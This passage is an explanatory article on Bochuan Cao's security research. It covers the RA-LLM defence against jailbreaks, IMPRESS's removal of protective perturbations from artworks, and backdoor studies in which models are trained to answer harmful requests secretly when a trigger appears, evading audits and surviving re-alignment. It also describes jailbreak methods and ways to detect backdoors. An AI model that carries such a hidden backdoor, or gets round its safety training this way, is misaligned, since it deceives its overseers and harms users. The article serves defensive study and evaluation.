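# Bochuan Cao's research on jailbreaks, backdoored language models and image protection

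## Bochuan Cao and the RA-LLM defence

Bochuan Cao is a machine-learning security researcher, known mainly for RA-LLM, a defence against prompts that trick chatbots into answering harmful requests. He earned his bachelor's degree from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in 2022 and began a doctorate under Jinghui Chen at Pennsylvania State University that August. *SkillGrad* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a paper Cao co-wrote on improving the instruction files that AI agents load, still listed him at Penn State's College of Information Sciences and Technology in May 2026.

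RA-LLM, short for "robustly aligned LLM" (large language model), was released as a preprint in September 2023 and presented at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, in August 2024. Bochuan Cao shares first authorship with Yuanpu Cao, and Jinghui Chen lists the two as equal contributors on his homepage. Bochuan Cao is also first author of IMPRESS (2023), a study of protective changes to images, and second author of two papers on getting round safety training. One is a 2024 study of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model. The other is WordGame, a jailbreak released as a preprint in 2024 and published in a conference volume in 2025. All three papers are relevant to RA-LLM because each examines what happens when an input or a model differs from what a defender expected.

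### Safety alignment and jailbreaks

A large language model learns from a huge body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Some of that text is harmful, so after this training the model may write a phishing email as readily as harmless text. Developers therefore train it further to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety alignment. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and developers use their preferences as the reward in further training. In another method, an AI judges the answers against a short list of written principles. After either method, the model usually refuses plainly harmful requests with a stock apology.

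A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-aligned model answer a request it would normally refuse. People write some jailbreaks by hand, often as a role-play in which the model speaks as a character without rules, and generate others with software. GCG searches for a string of apparently meaningless tokens (words or pieces of words) that makes the model more likely to comply. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to generate variations on a handwritten jailbreak, and TAP uses a second language model to revise a prompt until it works.

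### How RA-LLM works

Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, reasoned that a jailbreak does not remove a model's ability to recognise a harmful request. The added text only masks the request, and it tends to stop working after small changes. So if one damages the prompt at random, the refusals should come back. The procedure needs no retraining and no second model:

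1. The model answers the full prompt. If the answer opens with a refusal, RA-LLM rejects the request.
2. If not, RA-LLM makes *n* copies of the prompt, deletes a random share *p* of the tokens from each, and gives every copy to the model.
3. If more than a share *t* of the copies draws a refusal, RA-LLM rejects the request. Otherwise the user receives the answer to the full prompt.

RA-LLM detects a refusal by matching the response's opening words against a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I can not". The model therefore needs to produce only about ten tokens for each shortened copy.

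The default settings are *n* = 20, *p* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.2. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to "write a letter that tricks a pensioner into sending me her savings" and adds eight nonsense tokens that make the model comply. Counting each word as one token, the prompt has 20 tokens, and every copy keeps 14 of them. One copy might read "write letter that tricks pensioner into sending her savings", followed by five of the eight nonsense tokens. The request is still clear and the nonsense no longer works, so the model refuses. Four refusals out of 20 would be exactly 20%, which is not more than *t*, so rejection takes five. If the fifth refusal comes at the ninth copy, RA-LLM stops there. (The paper's appendix on running time puts the number at four, but the algorithm as printed demands a share strictly above the threshold.)

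Counting refusals over many copies turns a modest difference in prompts' refusal rates into a large difference in their chances of rejection. The deletions in each copy are independent, so these chances can be calculated with the binomial distribution, though the calculation is not in the paper. At the default settings, a prompt whose shortened copies have a 10% refusal rate has about a 4% chance of rejection. At a 30% refusal rate the chance is 76%, and at 50% it is over 99%.

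### What has to be true for it to work

RA-LLM detects harmful requests only through the underlying model's refusals, so that model must already refuse a harmful request when someone asks it plainly. Cao and colleagues include this assumption in their threat model, which describes the attacker and the target. A model that would answer the plain request would probably answer the shortened copies too, so RA-LLM would count almost no refusals.

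The defence also works only if the shortened copies keep the harmful meaning. The pensioner request means the same without "a" and "me", but without "tricks" and "savings" it is only about a letter to a pensioner. In a prompt of 20 tokens, two particular words both survive in 48% of copies, and four all survive in only 21%. A request that looks harmful only when four specific words are present would therefore be right at the rejection threshold, even if the attack text had stopped working entirely.

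The attack text, on the other hand, has to stop working when words are removed. This is plausible for a GCG string, since the search tunes its tokens to work together. It is less clear for a long role-play, which can make the same point in several sentences and remain readable with three words in ten missing. Among the real examples that Cao and colleagues print, the model refuses one shortened copy of a prompt but fully answers another, so testing a single copy would be unreliable.

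Harmless prompts must also go through this process without triggering refusals. Cao and colleagues give the example of "Do you like apples?", which can become "Do you apples?". The model may respond to the garbled question by apologising that it cannot answer, and a check that looks only at opening words may count the apology as a refusal. They therefore set the threshold above zero.

### The theorem and its reach

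Cao and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Take a harmful request of *N* tokens and an attack text of *M* tokens, inserted as one block anywhere in the request. Then imagine the same request with *M* blank padding tokens in place of the attack text. Under Theorem 3.1, RA-LLM with enough copies will reject the attacked prompt if two conditions hold. The request must be long enough, *N* ≥ *M*(1 − *p*)/*p*, so that the deletions are able to remove the whole attack text. And wherever the padding sits, the model must refuse shortened copies of the padded request with a probability greater than *t* + *c*, where

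*c* = 1 − C(*N*, *K*) / C(*N* + *M*, *K*), with *K* = (*N* + *M*)(1 − *p*).

Here *K* is the number of tokens each copy keeps, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that the deletions remove every attack token, so *c* is the chance that at least one remains.

If a shortened copy of the attacked prompt contains no attack tokens, it is identical to a shortened copy of the padded prompt, so the model responds to both in the same way. Only the copies that keep at least one attack token can differ, and they make up a share *c* of the total. The attack can therefore lower the probability of refusal by at most *c*. If that probability started above *t* + *c*, it is still above *t*, and RA-LLM rejects the prompt.

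The scope of this guarantee depends on the size of *c*, which Cao and colleagues do not calculate for their own settings, so the calculation here is not theirs. With *p* = 0.3, a single attack token survives 70% of the time, so *c* = 0.7 and *t* + *c* = 0.9. The model would have to refuse more than 90% of the shortened padded copies, which is demanding but possible. With two attack tokens, the chance that both disappear is slightly less than 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so *c* is above 0.91 and *t* + *c* is above 1.11. No request can meet that condition, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Longer attack texts push *c* higher still, so at the default settings the theorem covers only attack texts of one token.

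Changing the settings does not solve the problem. To cover an attack text of 20 tokens with *t* at 0.2, RA-LLM would have to delete more than 92% of every prompt. The length condition also requires the request to be at least two and a third times as long as the attack text when *p* = 0.3. A one-line question inside a role-play of several paragraphs does not meet that condition.

The guarantee is this weak because the proof allows for the worst case, in which one surviving attack token is enough to make the model comply. Actual attack texts stop working much more easily, but the theorem doesn't take this into account, so the case for RA-LLM depends on experiments.

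### The original results

Cao and colleagues tested RA-LLM on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, two small open models of the time, and in one experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For the optimised attacks, they used 150 harmful requests with GCG strings that had already broken a model's alignment. For the handwritten attacks, they took the five jailbreaks that users of a sharing site rated highest in September 2023 and paired each with 30 harmful questions. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that received a meaningful reply without a typical refusal.

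| Attack | Model | Success without RA-LLM | Success with RA-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, tuned to each request | Vicuna-7B | 98.7% | 10.7% |
| GCG, tuned to each request | Guanaco-7B | 96.0% | 6.7% |
| Handwritten | Vicuna-7B | 98.7% | 12.0% |
| Handwritten | Guanaco-7B | 94.7% | 9.3% |
| Handwritten | GPT-3.5 | 82.0% | 8.0% |
| TAP | Vicuna-7B | 98.0% | 16.0% |
| TAP | Guanaco-7B | 98.0% | 12.7% |
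| AutoDAN | Vicuna-7B | 90.7% | 42.0% |
| AutoDAN | Guanaco-7B | 98.7% | 16.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, RA-LLM reduces attack success rates from nearly 100% to around 10% or less. That is fair for GCG and roughly fair for the handwritten prompts, but AutoDAN still succeeded against Vicuna more than 40% of the time. AutoDAN produces readable prose, which probably survives deletion better than a GCG string. This cannot be the whole explanation, because TAP's prompts are also readable and were much less successful.

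To measure the effect on ordinary users, Cao and colleagues asked the models 150 questions from real Bing searches and recorded the benign answering rate, the share of harmless requests that a model still answers. With the defence, the rate fell from 99.3% to 98.7% on Vicuna and from 95.3% to 92.0% on Guanaco, and stayed at 99.3% on GPT-3.5. Deleting more of the prompt stopped more attacks but also blocked more harmless questions. Raising the threshold on Vicuna to 0.35 removed the loss on harmless questions but let 15.3% of GCG attacks through.

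Other defences did worse at either stopping attacks or answering benign requests. A filter that blocks improbable-looking text stopped every GCG attack on Vicuna but none of the handwritten ones. When Vicuna judged whether its own answers were harmful, the share of benign requests it answered dropped to 68.7%.

RA-LLM added less than 20% to the running time, about four seconds on top of 21 for Vicuna and 30 for Guanaco. But Cao and colleagues measured these times on attack prompts, where RA-LLM can stop at the fifth refusal. A harmless prompt has to go through most of the 20 copies, and running all 20 added 42% to 44%. The increase is larger for someone who pays by the token. Cao and colleagues estimated the extra cost at 1.25 times the normal bill at GPT-4's prices and about 1.5 times at GPT-3.5's. They also tried three attacks designed with knowledge of RA-LLM, and none defeated it.

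### SmoothLLM and later evaluations

Within weeks of RA-LLM, Alexander Robey and three co-authors published SmoothLLM, a similar defence. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt, where RA-LLM deletes tokens, and goes with the majority of the model's answers. Unlike RA-LLM's theorem, SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that attack texts are fragile. Robey (2025), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, gives the guarantee for attack texts that are "*k*-unstable", meaning that they always fail once at least *k* of their characters have changed.

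That gives a usable number, but only under an assumption that real attacks do not strictly satisfy. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this assumption with a weaker one, under which a damaged attack may still succeed with a small probability estimated from data. The resulting certificate holds only for the kinds of attack that supplied the data, and the supporting tests used models of no more than seven billion parameters. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a general analysis of smoothing defences and adds a step that repairs the disrupted prompt.

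Two independent teams have since compared RA-LLM and SmoothLLM with other defences, and RA-LLM did well at stopping attacks in both comparisons. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *TeleAI-Safety*, ran 19 attacks against 29 defences on Vicuna-7B and named RA-LLM among the strongest. The unweighted average of their published attack success rates is about 13% with RA-LLM, the lowest of the 29, about 23% with SmoothLLM, and 51% with no defence. These rates are uncertain because the automated judges that decided whether an attack had succeeded often disagreed. The comparison of defences also measures only attack success, so a defence that refused every prompt would have ranked first.

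Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *AISafetyLab*, ran 13 attacks on a later version of Vicuna-7B. RA-LLM cut the average success rate from 61.2% to 11.8%, while SmoothLLM cut it to 43.5%. They also tested the model on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. It refused 5.2% of these with no defence, 22.0% with SmoothLLM and 93.2% with RA-LLM.

The two tests used very different questions, which probably explains why this result is so far from that of the original paper, where Vicuna still answered 98.7% of harmless questions. Few Bing searches are close to a forbidden subject. A question in the style of XSTest, such as how to kill the weeds in a lawn, is innocent because of one or two words, and random deletion will often remove them. At the default settings, RA-LLM rejects a prompt about nine times in ten even if the model refuses only 35% to 40% of the shortened copies.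 On present evidence, RA-LLM causes few problems for users whose questions are far from anything harmful, but it is close to unusable for those who ask about medicines, weapons in history or computer security.

Zhang and colleagues also found that RA-LLM reduced the success rate of GCG from 82% to 6%, but lowered the success rate of an attack that translates the request into a less common language only from 36% to 32%. Translation adds no fragile text for RA-LLM's deletions to break, and a model that has learned to refuse mainly in English may not refuse the translated request even when it is intact. Both teams tested the defences on versions of Vicuna-7B, which Zhang and colleagues chose because its safety is relatively weak, so neither comparison measures how RA-LLM would do on a current model.

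## IMPRESS and the removal of protective changes to images

RA-LLM relies on the fragility of text that an attacker has crafted to mislead a model. In 2023 Cao also studied this kind of fragility in images, where the crafted changes came from people trying to protect their own work. Artists and photographers can add a protective perturbation, a barely visible change meant to stop an image generator from learning from a picture or editing it. In *IMPRESS*, Cao, Li and colleagues asked whether these changes survive purification, which is processing meant to remove the perturbation but keep the picture's content.

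### How an image generator copies a style or edits a photograph

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion, an openly available latent diffusion model. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced the design to avoid the heavy computation of working on every pixel. An encoder, E, compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers called a latent, and a decoder, D, turns a latent back into a picture. During training, random noise is added to the latent in steps, and a denoising network learns to predict that noise with the help of a text prompt. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise step by step, and decodes the result.

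People copy an artist's style by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on that artist's work. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) reported in *Glaze* that 20 pictures can be enough and that the process takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The copier includes the artist's name in each picture's caption, so the model links the name to the style and can then produce any subject in that style.

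The model can edit a photograph without further training. It encodes the photograph as a latent, adds noise to it, and then removes the noise while following a prompt such as "A person in an airplane". The face can stay the same while the model generates a new background.

### Glaze and PhotoGuard

Glaze is a free tool that Shan and colleagues developed with professional artists to prevent style copying. It first picks a target style clearly different from the artist's own. A style-transfer model repaints the artwork *a* in the target style, which gives a second picture *s* with the same content. Glaze then searches for a perturbation δ that solves

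minimise ‖E(*s*) − E(*a* + δ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(*a*, *a* + δ) − Δ, 0).

The first term is small when the encoder gives the protected artwork nearly the same latent as the repainted one. The second term penalises the perturbation only when the visible change exceeds a limit, Δ, as measured by LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person. The weight of this penalty is α. Since *a* and *s* differ mainly in style, most of the allowed change goes towards style, and a model fine-tuned on the protected pictures learns the wrong style for the artist's name. In surveys of more than 1,000 artists, 93% of respondents rated the protection as successful.

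*Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhotoGuard to protect photographs from AI editing. One version changes the photograph so that the model's latent representation of it resembles that of an unrelated target, such as a plain grey image. A stronger but slower version takes the whole model into account and pushes the edited picture towards the target. Salman and colleagues argued that the method would be fully effective only if developers of image generators supported it.

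### How IMPRESS removes a perturbation

A latent diffusion model can also process a picture without a prompt. It encodes the picture, adds noise, removes the noise and decodes the result, which should look almost the same as the input. Cao and colleagues found that this holds only for unprotected pictures. A Monet painting came back nearly unchanged, while its Glaze-protected copy came back visibly different and closer to the target style. This happens because the protected picture looks like the original but has the latent of another picture, and the decoder receives only the latent.

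Someone who wants to remove the protection doesn't have the original to compare with. Cao and colleagues therefore replaced the goal of matching the original with two conditions that need only the protected picture and the model:

- **Similarity.** The purified picture must look like the protected one. The perturbation is barely visible, so a picture close to the protected version is also close to the original.
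- **Consistency.** The purified picture must come back almost unchanged from the model, as a clean picture does.

If *y* is the protected picture, IMPRESS searches for the purified picture *x* that solves

minimise ‖*x* − D(E(*x*))‖² + α · max(LPIPS(*x*, *y*) − Δ, 0).

The first term measures inconsistency and the second penalises visible differences from *y* that exceed a budget. The search starts from the protected picture plus a little random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to lower the total.

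A strict consistency test would compare *x* with the output of the whole model, including the stages that add and remove noise. Cao and colleagues left those stages out because optimising through them is difficult. Without a prompt, the denoising network is only supposed to restore the latent that the encoder produced, so decoding that latent directly should give nearly the same picture as the full process.

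An image may meet both conditions and still differ from the original. Encoding and decoding remove some fine detail, so a slightly blurred image may pass the consistency test more easily than a sharp one.

### The experiments on style and editing

For the style experiment, Cao and colleagues drew 124 works per artist from WikiArt, a collection of labelled paintings. They fine-tuned a model on 24 of them and used captions from the other 100 as prompts for new pictures. They counted an attempt to copy the style as a success if a classifier ranked the artist's genre among its top three of 39 genres. They used two classifiers, one based on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and the other on a diffusion model.

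| Pictures used for fine-tuning | Success, CLIP classifier | Success, diffusion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| Protected by Glaze | 42.5% | 42.9% |
| Protected, then noise added | 47.9% | 40.9% |
| Protected, then JPEG compression | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Protected, then resized | 66.6% | 68.0% |
| Protected, then IMPRESS | 87.0% | 82.3% |

Shrinking and re-enlarging the pictures undid half of Glaze's effect as measured by CLIP, and IMPRESS undid about 92%. As measured by the diffusion classifier, IMPRESS undid 75%, still much more than the simple methods did.

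IMPRESS's advantage over JPEG compression almost disappeared in the editing experiment. Cao and colleagues protected 80 photographs from the Helen collection of faces with the stronger version of PhotoGuard, then asked a model to change the backgrounds. They compared each result with the same edit of the unprotected photograph. On PSNR, which measures pixel-level similarity in decibels, IMPRESS scored 15.61 and JPEG compression 15.51, against 14.24 with no purification. On SSIM, which measures structural similarity, JPEG was slightly better, at 0.52 against 0.49 for IMPRESS. Cao and colleagues concluded that protection against editing is especially fragile. The results support that conclusion but give little reason to use IMPRESS instead of JPEG compression.

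### An attempt to build a resistant protection

IMPRESS would have little to correct if a protection already satisfied the consistency condition, so Cao and colleagues tried to build one that did by adding the consistency term to Glaze's objective. With the most effective weight on that term, copying succeeded 40.8% of the time before purification and 81.9% after it. With a much larger weight, copying succeeded 77.1% of the time even without purification, so almost no protection remained. A more sophisticated optimisation method did not help much either.

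They offered two explanations: three competing terms are hard to balance, and the new term may conflict with the purpose of the protection. The conflict follows from the formulas. Glaze moves the latent of the protected artwork towards that of *s*, so the decoder produces something like *s*, while consistency requires it to produce something like *a*. Both can hold only if *a* and *s* look alike, but Glaze chooses *s* to look different.

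This argument applies to protections that work through the encoder. A perturbation aimed at the denoising network could in principle mislead the model while leaving D(E(*x*)) almost intact. The experiment does not rule that out.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Glaze's makers keep its code private to make attacks harder. Cao and colleagues tested a version they rebuilt from an April 2023 preprint, which seems to have been much weaker than the original. In Shan and colleagues' own tests on historical artists, CLIP ranked the artist's genre in its top three for only 4% of the pictures imitating protected art. The figure for the rebuilt version was 42.5%. Differences in fine-tuning could explain part of the gap, but IMPRESS may have had less protection to remove than the original Glaze provides.

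In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the IMPRESS code against Glaze. They also objected that Cao and colleagues had concentrated on famous painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles the model knew before any fine-tuning. When Shan and colleagues tried two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the copies had obvious flaws. So did copies of the smooth surfaces of two nineteenth-century painters, Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin. IMPRESS also blurred clean artwork.

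Shan and colleagues' criticism of the CLIP measure is probably their most damaging. A very poor Cubist painting is still recognisably Cubist, so a classifier may count it as a successful copy even though no customer would mistake it for the artist's work. They had used the measure themselves, to supplement artists' ratings, and dropped it in October 2023. But their evidence against IMPRESS consists of sample pictures from a handful of artists, and they had an obvious interest in the outcome. Settling the question required people to judge the copies.

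IMPRESS also raises an ethical problem. Cao and colleagues present it as a platform for evaluating protections, but it does this by removing them, and someone who wants to copy an artist's style can use the same code. They did share the code and discuss the attack with Glaze's makers before publication.

### Human judges and simpler attacks

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran the missing human study in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested the released Glaze program and two other protections, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on art by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each comparison, five online workers chose between a picture copied from protected art and one copied from unprotected art. If the protection had no effect, workers would choose the picture copied from protected art about half the time.

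The most successful attack was "noisy upscaling", which adds random noise to a picture and then enlarges it with a standard tool. Its median score was above 40% against all three protections. It did as well on contemporary artists (43.5%) as on historical ones (42.2%), so the objection about famous painters is not a defence of protective perturbations in general. Glaze was also weak when nobody tried to remove it. With a common fine-tuning script, workers preferred the copy from protected art 30% of the time, whereas Glaze's original results implied 10% at most.

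Hönig and colleagues called the main idea of IMPRESS sound, but they found that IMPRESS++, their extended version with a different loss and extra denoising, had no significant advantage over simpler attacks. Most of their judges were not artists, because most of the artists they approached were reluctant to take part. They argue that the opinion of ordinary people still matters because ordinary people buy art.

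The Glaze team confirmed part of these findings and released version 2.1, which better resists noisy upscaling. They replied that the attack discards detail from the original, which particularly harms faces and textured or high-contrast art. They also rejected the view that imperfect protection is worse than none, comparing Glaze to antivirus software, which people update as threats change. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an artist can protect and upload a picture again but, as Hönig and colleagues point out, the older copy may survive in an archive or on someone's computer. The team warns on the Glaze website that the tool is "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry".

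In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used the publicly available protection tools to make protected examples and trained a network to recognise the perturbations. LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures protected by NightShade, a related tool meant to corrupt models that train on the pictures. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the network reconstructs the perturbation, which has a more regular structure than the picture, and subtracts it. Unlike LightShed, IMPRESS needs no examples of the protection it removes.

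### The tests of 2026

In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues found that removing protection often doesn't require specialised tools. They gave protected pictures to ordinary image generators with instructions such as "Denoise the image", and this weakened or removed six kinds of protection. In their small user study of 21 people, LightShed failed to remove Mist, while pictures cleaned with OpenAI's GPT-4o gave better results. They also tried to make one protection resistant by including the denoising model in its design, but the attack still worked on 83% of the 17 pictures they tested. As with the modified Glaze in the IMPRESS study, the extra requirement made the protection hard to optimise.

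*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (Zhao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct later test of IMPRESS, with 2,100 editing tasks against six protections. The table gives the PSNR of pictures edited with Stable Diffusion 1.5, measured against edits of the clean originals. EditorClean, Zhao and colleagues' own method, redraws the picture with FLUX, a generator whose architecture differs from Stable Diffusion's.

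| Protection | No purification | IMPRESS | JPEG | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 15.25 | 16.27 | 18.53 |
| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 13.74 | 16.94 | 19.35 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 15.94 | 18.35 | 19.32 |
| Mist | 14.57 | 14.10 | 16.32 | 17.87 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 | 14.33 | 16.39 | 17.52 |
| SDS | 16.03 | 15.46 | 16.98 | 19.14 |

IMPRESS did worse than JPEG compression every time, and worse than doing nothing against five of the six protections. Halving the permitted strength of the perturbations did not change this pattern. IMPRESS also took 12 minutes per picture, compared with about one minute for EditorClean. Zhao and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to errors that build up as IMPRESS repeatedly encodes and decodes the picture. They tested the version of PhotoGuard that targets the encoder, where IMPRESS should have had a clear inconsistency to correct,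 so its failure there is hard to attribute to the shortcut of leaving out the diffusion process.

Zhao and colleagues did not test IMPRESS on Glaze or on style copying, where Cao and colleagues had reported their best results. Even so, IMPRESS now looks like a poor purification method that led to a correct conclusion about the protections. Users may not need to purify images at all. When Zhao and colleagues gave protected pictures to five newer editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, all five made the requested edits about as well as on clean pictures. The perturbations had been tuned to Stable Diffusion 1.5, and they still spoiled edits on the closely related version 2.0.

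Researchers are still developing new protections. *MIRAGE* (2026) is aimed at closed commercial editors, which, according to the paper, earlier work did not address. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) trains a perturbation generator to withstand JPEG compression, resizing and noise. Those attacks are easy to carry out, and resisting them does not show that a protection would survive having the picture redrawn by an image generator. IMPRESS is still used to test protections, for example as one of the purification attacks in the evaluation framework *PREEMPT* (2026).

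### IMPRESS and RA-LLM compared

IMPRESS can be read as RA-LLM with the roles reversed, although this is an interpretation and not a finding of either paper. Both methods exploit the fragility of perturbations tuned to mislead a model, but RA-LLM does so to defend against jailbreaks, while IMPRESS does so to remove protection from images.

| | RA-LLM | IMPRESS |
|---|---|---|
| Who adds the perturbation | Someone seeking a harmful answer | Someone protecting a picture |
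| Who tries to defeat it | The operator of the chatbot | Someone who wants to copy or edit the picture |
| How the input changes | Random deletion | Optimisation towards consistency |
| What the method checks | Refusals of shortened prompts | Difference between a picture and its reconstruction |
| What the method produces | A decision to answer or reject | A purified picture |

RA-LLM randomly deletes parts of its copies of a prompt only to decide whether to accept it, and if it does, the user still receives an answer to the full text. IMPRESS has to produce a usable picture, so any damage stays in the result. The closest equivalent to random deletion in the image study was adding random noise, which barely weakened Glaze and made edits of PhotoGuard-protected pictures worse.

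A chatbot's operator also has more control than an artist, because the operator can change the model as well as the filter. In the RA-LLM paper, Cao and colleagues suggest training the model to begin its refusals of harmful requests with a special token, so that RA-LLM could tell them apart from other failures to answer. An artist controls only the picture and cannot choose which model someone will use on it.

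The operator also has an advantage over the artist in timing. RA-LLM processes a jailbreak after the attacker has written it, although the attacker can then write another. An artist has to choose a perturbation before publishing a picture, and anyone who has downloaded it can keep trying new methods of removing the perturbation from the same copy.

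## What the backdoor and WordGame studies show about RA-LLM

An operator controls both the chatbot and its filter, but RA-LLM makes good use of that control only if the model's refusals are trustworthy and the harmful meaning of a request is visible in the prompt. Each of Cao's two attack studies casts doubt on one of these assumptions.

### Refusals from a model that someone has altered

Companies often build on open models, or fine-tuned versions of them, that someone else supplied and may have tampered with. Researchers already knew that a little fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove a model's refusals. But a safety audit easily exposes such a model, and re-alignment, which is further safety training, easily repairs it. Cao, Cao and Chen (2024), in *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections*, tested whether tampering could evade an audit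 and persist through re-alignment. They trained models to answer harmful requests when a secret signal was in the prompt and to refuse them otherwise.

The table gives the results for one version of the backdoor on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals before tampering | 100% | 99.7% | 85.3% |
| Refusals after tampering, no signal | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
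| Attack success with the signal | 96.3% | 99% | 96% |
| The same after moderate re-alignment | 92% | 91% | 81.7% |
| The same after the heaviest re-alignment | 25.3% | 72% | 72% |

An auditor who tried these requests without the signal would have found nothing wrong, and GPT-3.5 even looked safer than before. The backdoor was less well hidden on a second set of harmful requests, where the smaller Llama model's refusal rate fell from 98% to 82%. An auditor who could test the original model too might have noticed the drop.

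Heavy re-alignment also made the models less useful. Cao and colleagues report that the three models' scores fell by 15%, 25% and 9% on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of a model's answers from 1 to 10. These figures overstate the effect of re-alignment because they use the original models as the baseline, and the tampering had already caused part of the loss. Compared with the tampered models, the re-aligned models scored about 6%, 18% and 4% lower. Re-alignment still left most of the backdoor in Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5.

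The study assumes that the attacker can choose the training data freely. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider moderation tools, which might catch harmful examples before training. The defence they tested was re-alignment, and they do not report testing RA-LLM.

RA-LLM would probably have the same problem as the auditor, because it judges a prompt by the refusals of the same altered model. The model answers any shortened copy that still contains the signal, so RA-LLM counts no refusal for that copy. RA-LLM may still catch the request if the deletions destroy the signal, since the model then refuses as usual. If the signal is a single token and the model always refuses without it, RA-LLM has a 76% chance of rejecting the prompt at its default settings, which remove the token from 30% of the copies on average.

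Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger still activate many backdoors at high rates. Random deletion would therefore restore fewer refusals than the single-token calculation suggests.

RA-LLM also needs a model that can still recognise a harmful request once the attack text stops working. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in a backdoored model the signal makes the internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one. If RA-LLM consults such a model 20 times, all 20 answers have the same defect.

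### Finding and repairing a backdoor

An operator would therefore have to check the model itself before relying on its refusals. Microsoft built a scanner for this that needs no knowledge of the signal or the hidden behaviour. It prompts the model to reproduce text memorised in training, which often includes examples used to insert the backdoor. It then searches that text for suspicious strings and ranks them by their effect on the model's attention and output.

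*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The backdoors in those 41 models had a fixed output, such as a set phrase. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers produces a different output for each request, and Microsoft says that varied outputs make the signal harder to reconstruct. The scanner also requires the model's weights, so a company that only rents access to a model cannot scan it.

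In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their alternative is to take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly do not include the secret signal, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The two models therefore differ most on prompts that contain the signal or something close to it.

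Haselhorst and colleagues then ranked 518 groups of test prompts by this difference. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the top ten groups scored 0.69 and 0.80 for two models that other researchers had given jailbreak backdoors, compared with about 0.02 for a random order. The score for a third jailbreak backdoor was only 0.30. Haselhorst's team had chosen to include a few groups of prompts related to the signals, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An auditor whose collection had fewer related prompts might do worse.

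Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *ToxScreen*. They built about 800 backdoored models and assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no clean model for comparison. Three optimisation methods never found the signal and produced ordinary jailbreaks instead. Testing about 24,000 candidate tokens and ranking them by attack success put the true signal first in 14 of 28 cases. But Hughes and colleagues had added the true signal to the candidates, so this shows that a defender could recognise it, which is easier than finding it from nothing.

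The backdoors in Hughes and colleagues' models were often easier to notice than those in Cao's study. Some of the larger models with a backdoor to prevent refusals answered 23% to 45% of harmful requests without any trigger, which an ordinary audit would expose. Since no method reliably found every backdoor, Hughes and colleagues suggest treating unusual vulnerability to jailbreaks as a warning sign in itself.

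Repairs also work only partially. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads or half of another type of layer, the success rate of backdoors against refusals fell from about 21% to 10% or 7%, but the models kept only about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a more promising repair, targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while its internal activations are disturbed. This improved backdoor removal when the signal was unknown.

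*Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which Cao also co-wrote, uses the compromised model in its own defence. The AI agent checks whether its actions match its stated reasoning, and whether that reasoning matches the user's instruction. In database tasks, this reduced attack success to between 2% and 33%, compared with around 90% or more under other defences, but it also flagged 5% to 10% of normal behaviour. It works because deleting a table that nobody asked to delete is inconsistent with the instruction. It would probably not help a chatbot with a backdoor that stops it refusing harmful requests, because the harmful answer is what the user asked for.

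### Requests that the prompt does not state plainly

RA-LLM's other assumption can fail even when nobody has tampered with the model. In a GCG attack, the harmful request remains in plain words beside the nonsense, and deletion can expose it. In *WordGame*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied an attack that disguises the harmful part of a request and mixes harmless material into the exchange.

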